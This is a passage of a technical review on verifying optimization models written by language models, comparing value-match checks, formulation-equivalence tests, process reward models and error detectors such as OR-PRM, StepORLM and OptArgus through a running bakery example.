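If the formulation and code are right and the solver works properly, the optimal value is right too. The reverse is much less certain, as the missing tin limit shows. The 12% rate of structural errors among value matches is no worse than the rate in physics, where Yeadon and colleagues found unsound working in about one in six right answers.

An error that leaves the answer correct has worse consequences in optimization, though. A student who needs the answer to one question still has it. A company usually reuses an optimization model with new orders and prices, and the error may then produce a plan the company can't carry out.

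Because the parts of an optimization model are only weakly related to its optimal value, the information bound for TIPS is also weaker. Training a checker only on whether the value matches is therefore riskier for optimization models.

#### A cheap and reliable final check

In mathematics, a program can usually compare the final answer with a known one almost instantly. For an optimization model, it has to run a solver first. This takes milliseconds for the bakery model, but many models with whole-number variables are NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Xiu and colleagues note that the number of feasible solutions often grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

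The solver's result may not be reliable either. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal (2026) warn in *SOVER* that a solver can run out of time, suffer from numerical errors or stop at a solution that is only locally optimal.

When a solver reports an "optimal" solution, it has found the best solution to the optimization model it received, but that model may represent the wrong problem. *Right Answers, Costly Models* (2026) tested 11 general-purpose language models on 561 tasks, and they produced the correct value in 4,264 of 6,171 runs (69.1%). In some of the other runs, the solver still reported an "optimal" solution.

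### Many correct formulations

Comparing the formulation with a reference seems like an obvious alternative to comparing values, but correct formulations can look completely different. Let *t* be the total number of items the bakery bakes, so that *c* = *t* − *p*. The bakery's problem becomes

$$\text{maximise } 5t-p\quad\text{subject to}\quad t\le 10,\quad t-p\le 6,\quad 2\le p\le 8,\quad t\ge p$$

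with *t* and *p* whole numbers. The best plan has *t* = 10 and *p* = 4, which again means 6 cakes and 4 pies for 46 dollars. A comparison of the text would find many differences. But if someone changed *p* ≤ 8 to *p* ≥ 8 in the original, the comparison would find only one different symbol, although the best plan would now earn 42 dollars.

*Teaching LLMs to Think Mathematically* (2025) found this problem in a score based on shared words and symbols, which changed greatly with differences that didn't affect the meaning. *Augmenting Operations Research with Auto-Formulation of Optimization Models from Problem Descriptions* (2022) was an early attempt to avoid it. It converted each formulation to a standard form and compared the objective and constraints one by one. This removes differences in wording, but it would probably still reject the version that uses *t*.

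Newer methods compare formulations as graphs of variables and constraints. Zhu and Xu tested one such method on outputs from their three language models. It rejected 51 (about 22%) of the 233 cases in which they had proved the two feasible sets were the same. Some of these rejections may have been right, because two formulations can have the same feasible set but different objectives.

Bhattacharyya and Baranwal give a more exact test of equivalence. Let $C_A$ and $C_B$ be the constraints of two minimisation models, and $O_A$ and $O_B$ their objectives, all written in the same variables. The models have the same best solutions if, for all **x** and **y**,

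$$C_A(\mathbf x)\Leftrightarrow C_B(\mathbf x)$$

and, whenever **x** and **y** are both feasible,

$$O_A(\mathbf x)\le O_A(\mathbf y)\;\Leftrightarrow\;O_B(\mathbf x)\le O_B(\mathbf y)$$

Both models must allow the same plans and rank them in the same order. Changing dollars to cents, renaming variables, and substituting *t* − *p* for *c* all pass this test. Dropping the tin limit fails it, even though the optimal value stays the same.

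In their system, a language model proposes how the variables of two models correspond. A logic solver then looks for a plan that only one model allows, or for two plans that the models rank differently. If the bakery model were missing its tin limit, the solver could return 1 cake and 9 pies. The system correctly classified 149 of 150 pairs of nonlinear models, including all 50 that only looked equivalent. This is a strong result, although the researchers built the test set themselves. The method also needs a trusted formulation to compare against, which someone with a new problem won't have.

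Zhu and Xu object to treating equivalence as a single yes-or-no question. If the bakery's model omits the tin limit, it still has the right objective, optimal value and best plan, but the wrong feasible set. They therefore report each kind of agreement separately, and leave a result open when they can't prove it either way.

### What a solver adds to written reasoning

The earlier fence solution applies to one 40-metre fence. To see whether its reasoning works for 60 metres, someone has to write a new solution, and a language model may reason differently the second time. An optimization model can keep its data separate from its structure, so changing 6 moulds to 1 and running the solver again tests the same constraints.

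This can expose an error even without a reference answer. If the bakery has no pie tins, it can't bake the 2 pies it must make, so a correct model has no feasible plan. The model without a tin limit still returns 46. Li and Hai build tests from relations like this one, but they prove that the tests can't detect a constraint that never affects their results.

A solver also can't check a formulation against the problem text. Someone still has to judge whether "tins for 8 pies" means *p* ≤ 8, so detectors such as OptArgus use language models to compare the text, formulation and code. Proof checkers such as Lean similarly can't check whether a formal theorem states what its author meant. But writing the formal statement is most of the work in optimization modeling, whereas most of the work in a proof comes after that step.

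## Do process reward models improve optimization modeling?

Language models more often write optimization models with the correct optimal value when a process reward model (PRM) helps choose or correct their outputs, or helps train them. But simpler methods that use only the solver's results achieve much of the same gain. The main experiments judge success by whether the optimal value matches the reference, so they can't show whether PRMs reduce structural errors that leave that value unchanged.

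### Step checks on training data

An early use of step checks was to clean training data. *Step-Opt* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started with 260 solved problems and used GPT-4 to write harder or more varied versions, for example by adding a constraint. A prompted language model checked each new problem's description, then its solution's variables and constraints, and a fourth check ran the code. If a check failed, GPT-4 tried again until the example passed or reached a retry limit. This produced 4,464 examples.

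Llama-3-8B averaged 59.9% on four test sets after training on 3,000 of these examples, compared with 54.8% after training on 3,000 from ORLM, an earlier project. The gain was largest on ComplexLP, a set of undergraduate-level problems, where accuracy rose from 28.9% to 44.1%. Accuracy on the easiest set was lower than with the ORLM examples. The two datasets contain different problems, so this comparison doesn't show how much the checks contributed.

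The checks also missed errors. In one of the paper's training examples, the goal is to minimise the cost of allocating vehicles. The formulation maximises the cost while the code minimises it, a mismatch that running the code can't reveal.

### OR-PRM

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (*OR-PRM*, 2026) built what they describe as the first PRM for operations research. Their first version, trained on existing datasets, performed poorly, which they blamed on the data. They sampled 500 examples from each of four synthetic datasets and found errors in at least 16% to 31% of them, depending on the dataset. For Step-Opt, which they cite under an earlier name, the figure was at least 25%. In the worst dataset, about 84% of the errors were in the modeling, such as missing constraints, and 11% were in the code.

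They therefore filtered the data in three stages:

1. They ran the code and compared its value with the reference.
2. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, substituted the solver's plan into the written constraints to see whether it satisfied them.
3. GPT-4o compared the formulation with the problem text.

The second stage can catch code that violates its own formulation, but it can't detect a constraint missing from the formulation. If the bakery's formulation omitted the limit of 8 pie tins, it would pass the first two stages and only GPT-4o could reject it. Filtering and removing duplicates left 8,656 examples. The researchers checked 100 by hand and found about 96% correct.

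The researchers used tree search, following Luo and colleagues' method for mathematics, to label more than 550,000 steps based on whether rollouts reached the right value. GPT-4o then checked the parameters and variables, the objective and constraints, the code and the output, in that order. It stopped at the first error, described it and wrote a correction. The researchers put about 40,000 samples through this process and kept the roughly 20,000 on which the search and GPT-4o agreed.

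This is the consensus filtering that Zhang and colleagues used in mathematics. In optimization, it may discard some of the most useful examples. If GPT-4o flags the missing tin limit but the value is still right, the two labels disagree and the filter removes the example. Filtered labels may still be good enough, since PRMs trained on them in mathematics found many errors in solutions with right answers.

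OR-PRM is a 7-billion-parameter generative verifier. The researchers first trained it to imitate the written critiques. They then collected cases it had judged badly and used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

In one example, a family choosing properties can't buy both property 3 and property 4. With $x_i$ equal to 1 if they buy property *i*, the right constraint is $x_3+x_4\le 1$. A language model wrote $x_4\le x_3$, which means that if the family buys property 4, they must also buy property 3. OR-PRM explained the mistake and supplied the right constraint, which is more useful to a person than a low score.

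In the paper's example of a correct solution to the same problem, the printed formulation gives each property a tenth of its true cost but keeps the full budget. At those costs, the family could buy properties 1, 2 and 4 and earn 147,500 dollars a year, but the reported optimum is 135,000, so the code presumably used the right costs. OR-PRM still marked every part as correct and the code as matching the formulation. The error may have been introduced when the figure was prepared, but if OR-PRM was given the same text, it missed a structural error.

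### How much did OR-PRM's choices help?

Out of eight attempts, Wang and colleagues chose the one with the most steps that OR-PRM judged correct. The table shows overall accuracy on six test sets.

| Language model | Without OR-PRM (%) | Best of eight with OR-PRM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.9 | 42.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.8 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59.6 | 70.3 |
| LLMOPT, trained for optimization | 73.6 | 80.5 |

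The gain of 12.5 points for Qwen2.5-14B is the largest of the four, although parts of the paper describe it as an average. It also includes the benefit of having eight attempts. The ablations for the same language model give a better comparison:

| Method | EasyLP (%) | ComplexLP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Without OR-PRM | 66.2 | 3.6 |
| Majority vote | 50.8 | 3.6 |
| Majority vote, ignoring attempts without a numerical value | 88.3 | 9.9 |
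| OR-PRM before DPO | 79.6 | 6.3 |
| OR-PRM | 89.4 | 12.6 |
| At least one of eight right | 94.7 | 23.4 |

Taking a vote among the attempts that didn't fail achieves nearly all of the improvement. OR-PRM's extra 2.7 points on ComplexLP amount to only three of the 111 problems. Before DPO, OR-PRM did worse than the vote on both sets.

OR-PRM's critiques may be more useful for correcting a formulation than for choosing one. In another experiment, Qwen2.5-14B wrote a formulation, OR-PRM criticised it, and Qwen then wrote the code using both. First-attempt accuracy on ComplexLP rose from 3.6% to 27.0% for Qwen, and from 35.1% to 43.2% for GPT-4o. Qwen's gain of 23.4 points is much larger than the 9 points it gained on this set when OR-PRM chose among eight attempts. But the critiques can contain corrected constraints, so some of the gain may come from OR-PRM's own ability to model the problem.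 A control in which an ordinary language model wrote the critique would help separate the effect of that ability from the benefit of OR-PRM's training as a checker.

### StepORLM and judgement in hindsight

A verifier may lack the information to judge a variable definition until it has read the constraints. *StepORLM* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a generative verifier that reads a complete solution before judging any of its steps. A solution initially has nine steps, from restating the problem to writing the code.

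Their main example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the cheapest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. Suppose $x_{ij}$ is 1 if the tour goes directly from city *i* to city *j*. Requiring one arrival and one departure per city isn't enough, because the solver could return two separate loops. One remedy adds a variable $u_i$ for each city's position in the tour and, for *n* cities, the constraint

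$$u_i-u_j+n\,x_{ij}\le n-1$$

for every pair of different cities other than the starting city. If the tour goes from *i* to *j*, this becomes $u_j\ge u_i+1$, so positions must keep increasing. A loop that never visits the starting city can't satisfy this.

Another remedy needs only the $x_{ij}$ variables but uses a separate constraint for each group of cities, so the number of constraints grows exponentially with the number of cities. In the paper's example, a language model chose this method but left the constraints out of its code. The verifier then marked the earlier variable definition wrong because it didn't include $u_i$.

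That verdict is debatable, because the definition was mathematically valid and the error came later, when the code omitted the constraints. With five cities, ten constraints that forbid two-city loops would have been enough. The verifier's judgments partly reflect how likely a choice is to lead to working code, much as rollouts measure the chance of success rather than correctness.

A five-city test problem shows why step checks matter. Qwen3-8B's code left out the constraint against separate loops but still returned the right value, because the best tour costs 158 and the cheapest pair of loops costs 161. In a four-city problem that Wu and colleagues corrected, the same omission had made the benchmark's answer 50 instead of the correct 127.

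### Training the generator and verifier together

Zhou and colleagues first had GPT-4o create 50,000 problems with worked solutions and ran the code to check them. When a problem had several valid solutions, they kept the one with the best objective value. This rule is risky because leaving out a constraint, such as the bakery's oven limit, can improve the value but never worsen it.

They trained Qwen3-8B on these solutions to produce the first generator, then selected about 13,000 problems that it couldn't solve consistently. Each round of further training had three parts:

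1. The generator wrote four solutions to each problem. The solver tested the results, and the verifier judged every step.
2. The researchers formed pairs of solutions and trained the generator to prefer the better one.
3. They trained the verifier on its own judgements, keeping only those that agreed with the solver.

In each pair, a solution with the right result always beats one without it, and the pair gets a weight of 1. If the solver doesn't separate them, the solution with the larger share of correct steps wins, and the weight *w* is the difference between the shares. If the verifier accepts eight of nine steps in one solution and five of nine in the other, the weight is 3/9, or about 0.33. The loss is

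$$L=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[w\,\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big(\log\pi(\tau_w\mid x)-\log\pi(\tau_l\mid x)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

where $\pi(\tau\mid x)$ is the probability that the generator gives to solution τ for problem *x*, $\tau_w$ and $\tau_l$ are the winning and losing solutions, and β is a scaling constant. Pairs that differ only slightly therefore have little influence.

When both solutions have the right value, the verifier can still favour the one without a structural error, which is the main advantage over rewarding the value alone. The third part of each round works against this advantage, because when a solution passes the solver's test, the researchers keep the verifier's judgement only if it accepts every step. Suppose the verifier flags the missing tin limit in a bakery model that gives the correct value of 46 dollars. The filter discards that judgement but would keep one that approves the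 faulty model. Over several rounds, this could train the verifier to accept errors that leave the value unchanged.

### StepORLM's results

After three rounds of training with the verifier, StepORLM averaged 81.4% on first attempts across six benchmarks. Its base model, Qwen3-8B, scored 54.6%, and the much larger DeepSeek-V3 scored 75.4%. Most of the training gain came from first training the model to imitate GPT-4o's solutions. With Llama-3-8B, for which the paper reports each stage, the average rose from 16.1% to 69.4% after imitation and to 82.2% after the rounds with the verifier.

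The researchers also removed parts of the method:

| Version | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full training | 81.4 |
| Ordinary DPO, without weights | 78.0 |
| Verifier frozen at its initial state | 77.7 |
| No repeated rounds | 76.4 |
| No initial imitation | 64.6 |

Freezing the verifier lowered accuracy by 3.7 points on average. The largest drop was on ComplexLP, where accuracy fell from 79.3% to 68.5%. This is decent evidence that a better verifier helps training. But none of these versions removes the verifier and forms pairs from the solver's results alone. A poor verifier may be worse than none, so the drop from freezing it doesn't measure how much process supervision adds.

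The trained verifier can also choose among new solutions. The next table shows the results when it checks up to four attempts in turn and takes the first one it fully accepts. The last column uses solutions from ORLM, which had no part in training the verifier.

| Method | StepORLM's solutions (%) | ORLM's solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 81.4 | 65.0 |
| Majority vote | 83.5 | 65.9 |
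| Solver execution | 84.5 | 69.9 |
| Scoring PRM | 82.2 | 70.2 |
| StepORLM's verifier before the rounds | 83.2 | 68.7 |
| StepORLM's verifier after the rounds | 85.6 | 75.0 |

With StepORLM's own solutions, the verifier beat solver execution by only 1.1 points. The paper highlights gains of more than 9% over a single attempt on two hard benchmarks, but its table shows just one more correct answer on each, out of 18 and 42 problems. The ORLM result is more persuasive because the verifier led both solver execution and the scoring PRM by about five points, which suggests that it learned something useful about other models' solutions.

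This doesn't confirm the argument for hindsight. The initial verifier also read complete solutions but did worse than the scoring PRM on ORLM's output, so much of the later gain must come from training. Testing hindsight would require training the same verifier with and without access to later steps.

### Separate scorers for the formulation and the code

*PARM* (Fan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) treats optimization modeling as two steps, writing a formulation and writing its code, and trains a separate reward model for each. One language model writes 32 formulations, and the first reward model picks one. Another language model then writes 32 programs for that formulation, and the second reward model picks among them.

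The researchers ran the code and labeled a program good if it passed, and a formulation good if at least one program written from it passed. The formulation label resembles a hard Monte Carlo label and can be wrong in the same way. A formulation that omits a constraint can still be labeled good if a program adds the constraint or if its absence doesn't affect the optimal value. The researchers trained the scorers on pairs of good and bad outputs and left the language models that wrote the outputs unchanged.

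| Accuracy (%) | NL4OPT, 100 problems | IndustryOR, 100 problems | NLP4LP, 65 problems | ComplexOR, 19 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scorer | 39 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Formulation scorer only | 47 | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Code scorer only | 48 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Both scorers | 50 | 13 | 12 | 11 |
| Both, before training on optimization | 44 | 11 | 11 | 16 |

The scorers clearly helped on NL4OPT, where picking at random from 48 candidates gave no improvement. But general-purpose reward models already produced part of the gain, and training them on optimization problems added about eight correct answers across all 284 problems.

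The benefit on NL4OPT also disappeared when the language model was given error messages and a chance to retry. With one round of this debugging, accuracy was 53% without scorers and 52% with the trained ones. On IndustryOR, the trained scorers still raised accuracy from 9% to 15%.

The formulation scorer was much less reliable than the code scorer. Given one good and one bad output, it ranked the good one higher in 51% to 69% of pairs, depending on its base model and training data. Guessing would give 50%, and the code scorer reached 76% to 88%. Programs often fail visibly, while a formulation can look complete and still misrepresent the problem. In a similar experiment on grade-school mathematics, scoring the plan helped more than scoring the code. Judging an early step may therefore be harder in optimization, although noisier labels could also explain the difference.

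### Training on errors that stay local

*Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective* (Liu, Wu et al., 2026) introduces MIND, a training method based on the idea that an error in one part of a formulation often leaves the rest intact. MIND does not use a process reward model or score individual steps.

They had a language model compare 100 wrong outputs from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with correct formulations, and calculated

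$$\mathcal{E}=\frac{\text{wrong variables}+\text{wrong constraints}+\text{wrong objectives}}{\text{all variables, constraints and objectives}}$$

If we count the bakery's two variables, one objective and four business constraints, an output that gets only the tin limit wrong has a ratio of 1/7, or 0.14. The average ratio was 0.33. Liu and colleagues conclude that the components are fairly independent, but a low average is weak evidence for this. A more informative test would be whether constraints are wrong more often when a variable is wrong.

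MIND uses the errors in two ways. First, a stronger language model writes new problems that contain the same traps, such as a quantity that must be a whole number. MIND keeps a problem only if the code runs and another language model independently gets the same value. Second, when every attempt at a training problem fails, DeepSeek-V3 repairs the failed answer using a reference solution. The model being trained then learns from the repaired answer, which stays close to its own way of writing. VeriGate uses a PRM to address the same gap.

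The reward for ordinary attempts also has a part called modeling fidelity, but it compares only objective values:

$$R=0.2\left(1-\frac{|v-v^*|}{\max(|v|,|v^*|)}\right)+0.8\,R_{\text{acc}}$$

Here *v* is the value obtained, *v*\* is the reference and $R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. A bakery model that omits only the mould limit returns 48 instead of 46 and gets a reward of about 0.19. If it omits only the tin limit, it returns 46 and gets the full reward of 1. Both versions are missing one constraint, so the reward doesn't measure how faithful the formulation is.

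The two parts of MIND, new problems and repaired answers, each brought a small average gain. With 3,000 training examples and the same reinforcement learning method, the new problems raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.1%. With 10,000 examples, adding the repaired answers raised accuracy from 60.8% to 62.7%. Nearly all of the second gain came from OptMATH, a hard test set, where accuracy rose from 26.5% to 36.7%. On the other five sets, accuracy averaged 67.9% with repairs and 67.7% without. Repairing failed answers therefore seems most useful on problems that a language model rarely solves by itself.

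### Can the solver explain the gains?

*Solver-Informed RL* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without a process reward model or step labels. Its method, SIRL, rewards a response for following the required format, running without errors and returning the right value. In a second stage, right answers earn a bonus if the solver's model file shows an advanced technique, such as a large constant that switches a constraint on or off. Removing this stage lowered accuracy on ComplexLP from 62.1% to 55.0%. The bonus depends on the optimization model's structure, but it doesn't check whether each constraint is right.

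SIRL also limits how far the formulation and code can drift from those of a reference model, but it doesn't limit the earlier reasoning. Without any limit, the share of OptMATH programs that ran fell from 88.1% to 72.5%.

SIRL averaged 62.1% on five test sets, slightly above DeepSeek-V3's 61.0%. Training without any step labels raised SIRL's average by roughly 15 to 25 points. The exact gain is uncertain because the starting model averaged 37.6% in this paper but 47.4% on the same five sets in Liu and colleagues' paper.

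MIND's lead over SIRL is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues report 51.7% for SIRL on ComplexLP, about ten points lower than in SIRL's own paper. Using SIRL's own figures, MIND leads 63.9% to 62.1% on the five test sets they share. StepORLM's main comparison doesn't include SIRL, and the two papers use different versions of the test sets, so we can't tell from their published scores which method is better.

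Guan and Shen (2026) report in *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* that training on solver results matched or outperformed process-supervised fine-tuning with three different solvers. Their process-supervised baseline learned from worked examples, so this result supports outcome training but doesn't test a process reward model.

The solver can also provide more than a final value. When Chen and colleagues needed reference answers for new problems, they compared several attempts on four features: the optimal value, whether the model maximised or minimised, and its numbers of yes-or-no and other whole-number variables. Each attempt got the score

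$$S=\sqrt{n_{\text{value}}}+\sqrt{n_{\text{direction}}}+\sqrt{n_{\text{binary}}}+\sqrt{n_{\text{integer}}}$$

where each *n* is the number of attempts that share that feature. With five attempts from a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised average accuracy from 42.2% for a vote on values to 45.0%. It still can't detect a missing tin limit, since none of the four features changes.

*Beyond Verified Answers* tries to combine solver information with feedback on smaller parts of a response. Its method, SOLID, has the language model rescore its own response with extra information in the prompt, which gives a training signal for every token. SOLID uses the solver-readable model to decide which parts of the response should receive that signal. This may locate modeling choices better than one reward for the whole response, without needing a separate process reward model.

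### Were the steps more accurate?

There is little evidence on how accurately process reward models judge individual steps in optimization modeling. Wang and colleagues inspected 100 critiques and found 95% of the judgements correct, but they don't report OR-PRM's accuracy on a separate set of expert-labelled steps. Fan and colleagues measured how well their scorers ranked pairs, but the labels came from running code. StepORLM's evidence about individual steps consists of worked examples.

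Outcome training leaves plenty of room for improvement in optimization modeling. In the expert review by Li, Guo and colleagues, about a fifth of SIRL's optimization models that gave the right value had structural errors. A fair test of StepORLM would compare a generator trained with its verifier to one trained with only the solver's results, using the same problems and number of attempts. Experts would count the structural errors in both generators' models, including the models with the right value.

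## Can language models find and repair errors in a finished optimization model?

Language models can find many errors in a finished optimization model, but they miss a large share and sometimes flag correct work as wrong. Systems that check and revise their own models return the right value more often than systems that don't. It is less clear how much of this gain comes from finding errors, because a language model may write a better formulation on its second attempt without having found the error in its first.

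### Scoring the parts against a reference

The easiest case is one where a correct formulation already exists. Refai and Ahmed (2025), in *Peering Inside the Black Box*, scored the variables and constraints of generated formulations separately. For constraints, the two main scores are

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{matching constraints}}{\text{generated constraints}},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{matching constraints}}{\text{reference constraints}}$$

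The bakery has four business constraints, so a formulation that leaves out only the tin limit has a precision of 3/3 and a recall of 3/4, even though its optimal value is still correct.

A third score compares how matching constraints behave. It puts the same 100 random plans into both versions of each constraint and measures the difference:

$$E=\sqrt{\frac{1}{|C|\,n}\sum_{k\in C}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f_k(x_i)-\hat f_k(x_i)\big)^2}$$

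Here *C* is the set of matching constraints, *n* is the number of plans, and $f_k$ and $\hat f_k$ are the reference and generated versions of constraint *k*. If a language model writes *c* + 2*p* ≤ 10 for the oven instead of *c* + *p* ≤ 10, the left-hand sides of the two versions differ by 4 for any plan with 4 pies.

Refai and Ahmed tested GPT-5 and two small open models on four problems, using six prompts for each problem. All 24 of GPT-5's formulations returned the optimal value, but only 19 contained every reference constraint. On a problem about choosing a cheap diet, all 18 formulations from the three models returned the optimal value, but six lacked at least one constraint. Some of the missing constraints only required quantities to be nonnegative, and omitting them may not have mattered with the data given.

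Matching every reference constraint doesn't guarantee the correct optimal value either. For an aircraft-landing scheduling problem, two of DeepSeek Math's formulations did so but missed the optimal value by 75% and 92%. They contained only a quarter of the reference variables.

Refai and Ahmed conclude that constraint behaviour is the best predictor of the solver's result, based on a correlation of 0.92 between *E* and the error in the optimal value. Nearly all of this correlation comes from one output, in which LLaMA 3.1 missed the optimal value by a factor of 160. No other recorded error was larger than 1, and even if all the others were zero, the correlation would still be about 0.92.

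The scores can also penalise harmless differences. In the knapsack problem, which involves choosing which items to pack, LLaMA lost a third of its precision on four of six prompts because it added a constraint that the variables can't be negative. The constraint was redundant because the variables could only be 0 or 1.

### How OptArgus audits a model

Someone with a new problem has no reference formulation. OptArgus, the detector that Li and colleagues built around their classification of structural errors, needs only the problem text, the formulation and the code. It works in four stages:

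1. A language model called the conductor lists the problem's quantities, units, firm requirements and preferences, and links them to parts of the formulation and code.
2. The conductor sends the case to one or more of four specialists, for the objective, variables, constraints and implementation. A continuous variable for the number of lorries would suggest the variable specialist, for example, and a syntax error the implementation specialist.
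3. Each specialist reports suspected errors with their location, type, evidence and a score for how well the evidence supports them. The conductor can ask another specialist to follow up, since an odd objective may come from a badly defined variable.
4. Fixed rules merge duplicates, remove findings that merely follow from another error, and rank the rest. If nothing is left, OptArgus reports no error.

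The constraint specialist should detect when the bakery's formulation has no tin limit, and the implementation specialist should detect when the limit is in the formulation but missing from the code.

Li and colleagues compared OptArgus with a single detector that does the whole audit in one call. Both used DeepSeek-V3.2 and the same list of error types.

| Test | Measure | Single detector | OptArgus |
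|---|---|---|---|
| 484 correct models | No error reported (%) | 48.3 | 85.3 |
| 1,266 models with one injected error | Right family ranked first (%) | 72.3 | 76.7 |
| 1,266 models with one injected error | Exact type ranked first (%) | 33.9 | 40.3 |
| 1,266 models with one injected error | Findings per model | 2.15 | 1.22 |
| 6,292 outputs from 13 language models | F1 for detecting faulty outputs | 0.521 | 0.617 |

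On the natural outputs, OptArgus also identified each family of errors better than the single detector did. It was best at constraint errors, with an F1 of 0.579, and worst at implementation errors, with 0.431.

### What these scores mean for a user

OptArgus raises a false alarm on about one correct model in seven, while the single detector does so on more than half. When a model does contain an error, OptArgus's first finding usually points to the right part of the model but identifies the exact mistake only two times in five, so the finding is best treated as a suggestion about where to look.

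About a third of the natural outputs were faulty, so a detector that flagged every one would have an F1 of about 0.50. The single detector's F1 of 0.521 is barely better.

Li and colleagues don't give the precision and recall behind the 0.617, but a rough estimate is possible. If OptArgus flags 14.7% of the correct natural outputs, as it did with the 484 correct models, it would have to catch about 58% of the faulty outputs to reach 0.617, and about a third of its warnings would be false. By the same calculation, the single detector would catch 72% of the faulty outputs, and 59% of its warnings would be false. OptArgus may therefore miss more errors than the single detector but raise far fewer false alarms.

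False alarms matter more when the language model writing the formulations is good. About 15% of Kimi-K2.5's outputs were faulty. At the estimated rates, an audit of 1,000 such outputs would give 87 correct warnings and 125 false ones.

### Why OptArgus did better

The improvement may come more from detailed instructions than from using several specialists. Each specialist's prompt includes rules for deciding whether to report an error. When Li and colleagues removed a set of these rules but kept the specialists, the exact error type ranked first in only 22.8% of injected cases, below the single detector's 33.9%. The single detector's prompt contains similar versions of only some of these rules, so comparing it with the specialists doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the work.

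OptArgus also did worse without its final ranking rules. It reported no errors in only 63.6% of correct models, and its number of findings per injected error more than doubled. Sending every case to all four specialists helped little and used about 50% more tokens.

With another language model, Qwen3-Max-Preview, OptArgus again did better than the single detector on correct models and natural outputs, but it was no longer better at naming the exact error type (36.9% against 36.8%).

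### Translating the model back into words

Other systems check a model while building it, so they can revise it before giving an answer. *Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two checks that turn mathematics back into ordinary language.

In the structure check, a language model first describes what the formulation should contain. It names the general type of problem, such as maximum flow, then the variant, then the constraints needed. This can reveal requirements that the problem text leaves unstated, such as the rule that water entering an intermediate reservoir in a network must equal water leaving it. A second call to a language model writes the formulation, a third describes its structure, and a fourth compares the two descriptions.

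The solution check runs the code and describes the resulting plan in words, then another language model call looks for contradictions. In one example, the plan had closed warehouses still serving customers because the optimization model lacked a constraint linking deliveries to open warehouses. This check needs only a small invented dataset, which helps with large problems. Some of these took the solver over 1,000 seconds with the full data.

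With GPT-4o-mini, the full system averaged 64.3% accuracy across five benchmarks, compared with 32.7% for the same language model with a simple prompt. On IndustryOR, a set of 100 industrial problems, accuracy was 45% with both checks, 41% without the solution check and 29% without the structure check.

Liu and colleagues also measured how many errors each check caught in models written by language models:

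| Type of error | Structure check (%) | Solution check (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Variable | 83 | 95 |
| Constraint | 67 | 79 |
| Objective | 89 | 94 |
| Parameter | not reported | 72 |

Both checks did worst on constraint errors, except that the solution check did even worse on parameter errors. The solution check did better than the other check on constraint errors, which is surprising because it can detect only errors that affect the plan. The test may have contained few errors like the missing tin limit.

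Another test is weak evidence because 90% of the optimization models in it were faulty. The reported precision ranged from 83% to 93%, but a checker that rejected every model would have had a precision of 90%.

### Checking each transition

In *TriVAL*, by Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), the system checks its work at three points:

- *From text to specification*: a language model lists the facts, any ambiguities that affect the formulation, and how it has resolved them. A validator compares this list with the text.
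- *From specification to formulation*: four calls with different priorities each write a complete formulation, and another call picks one. The validator then examines its variables, constraints and objective.
- *From formulation to code*: the system runs the code and fixes execution errors, then the validator compares the code with the formulation.

The system makes a small correction when the mistake is local, such as a wrong bound. If the choice of variables is unsuitable, it writes new formulations, because patching one constraint would not help. When the solver returns an abnormal result but the code matches the formulation, the system revises the formulation instead of the code.

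Fang and colleagues removed only the validators from the system. The table gives the best accuracy from five runs with DeepSeek-V3.2. NL4COP is their own collection of 150 difficult problems, such as routing and scheduling.

| Version | IndustryOR (%) | NL4COP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All validators | 89.9 | 87.3 |
| No specification validator | 88.9 | 86.0 |
| No formulation validator | 85.9 | 76.0 |
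| No code validator | 87.9 | 84.0 |
| No validators | 78.8 | 69.3 |

The formulation validator contributed most, especially on the harder problems. This fits the types of error Fang and colleagues found in failed solutions to NL4COP. Without any validators, 30 failures came from constraint errors, 12 from variable errors and 4 from code errors. With all validators, these numbers fell to 12, 6 and 2.

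These figures rest on value match, so they can't show how many structural errors remain.

### Asking about sample plans

A language model may find it easier to judge a specific plan than a page of constraints. Abdul Rahman, Andrade Cuellar and colleagues (2026), in *VERISIMPL*, use the solver to produce such plans. Write a constraint as *e* ≤ 0 and let δ be a small positive number. The solver looks for a plan under each of three replacements, keeping the other constraints:

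$$e\le-\delta,\qquad e=0,\qquad e\ge\delta$$

The first plan satisfies the constraint with slack, the second barely satisfies it, and the third violates it. A language model then reads the problem text and labels each plan as allowed or not allowed.

Suppose the bakery's formulation wrongly includes *p* ≤ 5. The third replacement would give a plan with at least 6 pies, such as 4 cakes and 6 pies. The bakery has 8 tins, so the language model should allow this plan. That answer would contradict the formulation and expose the error.

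VeriSimpl also solves the original model, hides one value in the best plan and asks the language model to work it out. In a problem about trading timber, a faulty program counted storage costs several times. Given the purchases, sales and stock, the language model calculated a different profit, which exposed the mistake. A final question hides every value, so the language model has to solve the whole problem.

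The system writes up to ten programs and picks the one that passes the largest share of these checks. This raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 56.6% to 65.5% with GPT-4o and from 62.5% to 72.8% with DeepSeek-R1. The main comparison doesn't include majority voting, a strong competitor to OR-PRM, over the same programs.

VeriSimpl's checks can also indicate which answers are safer to trust. With GPT-4o, 91.5% of the answers that passed every check were right, but these made up only about a third of all right answers. With DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 78.5% and 23.0%. The 78.5% average is unreliable because it gives a set of 17 problems the same weight as the other sets, and apparently only three answers in that set passed every check. On NL4OPT, the largest set, 95.7% of the DeepSeek-R1 answers that passed every check were right.

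### When the generator and checker misread the text alike

The checks differ in how they would treat the bakery's missing tin limit:

| Check | What the language model compares | Can it find the missing limit? |
|---|---|---|
| OptArgus | Text, formulation and code | Yes, if a specialist notices |
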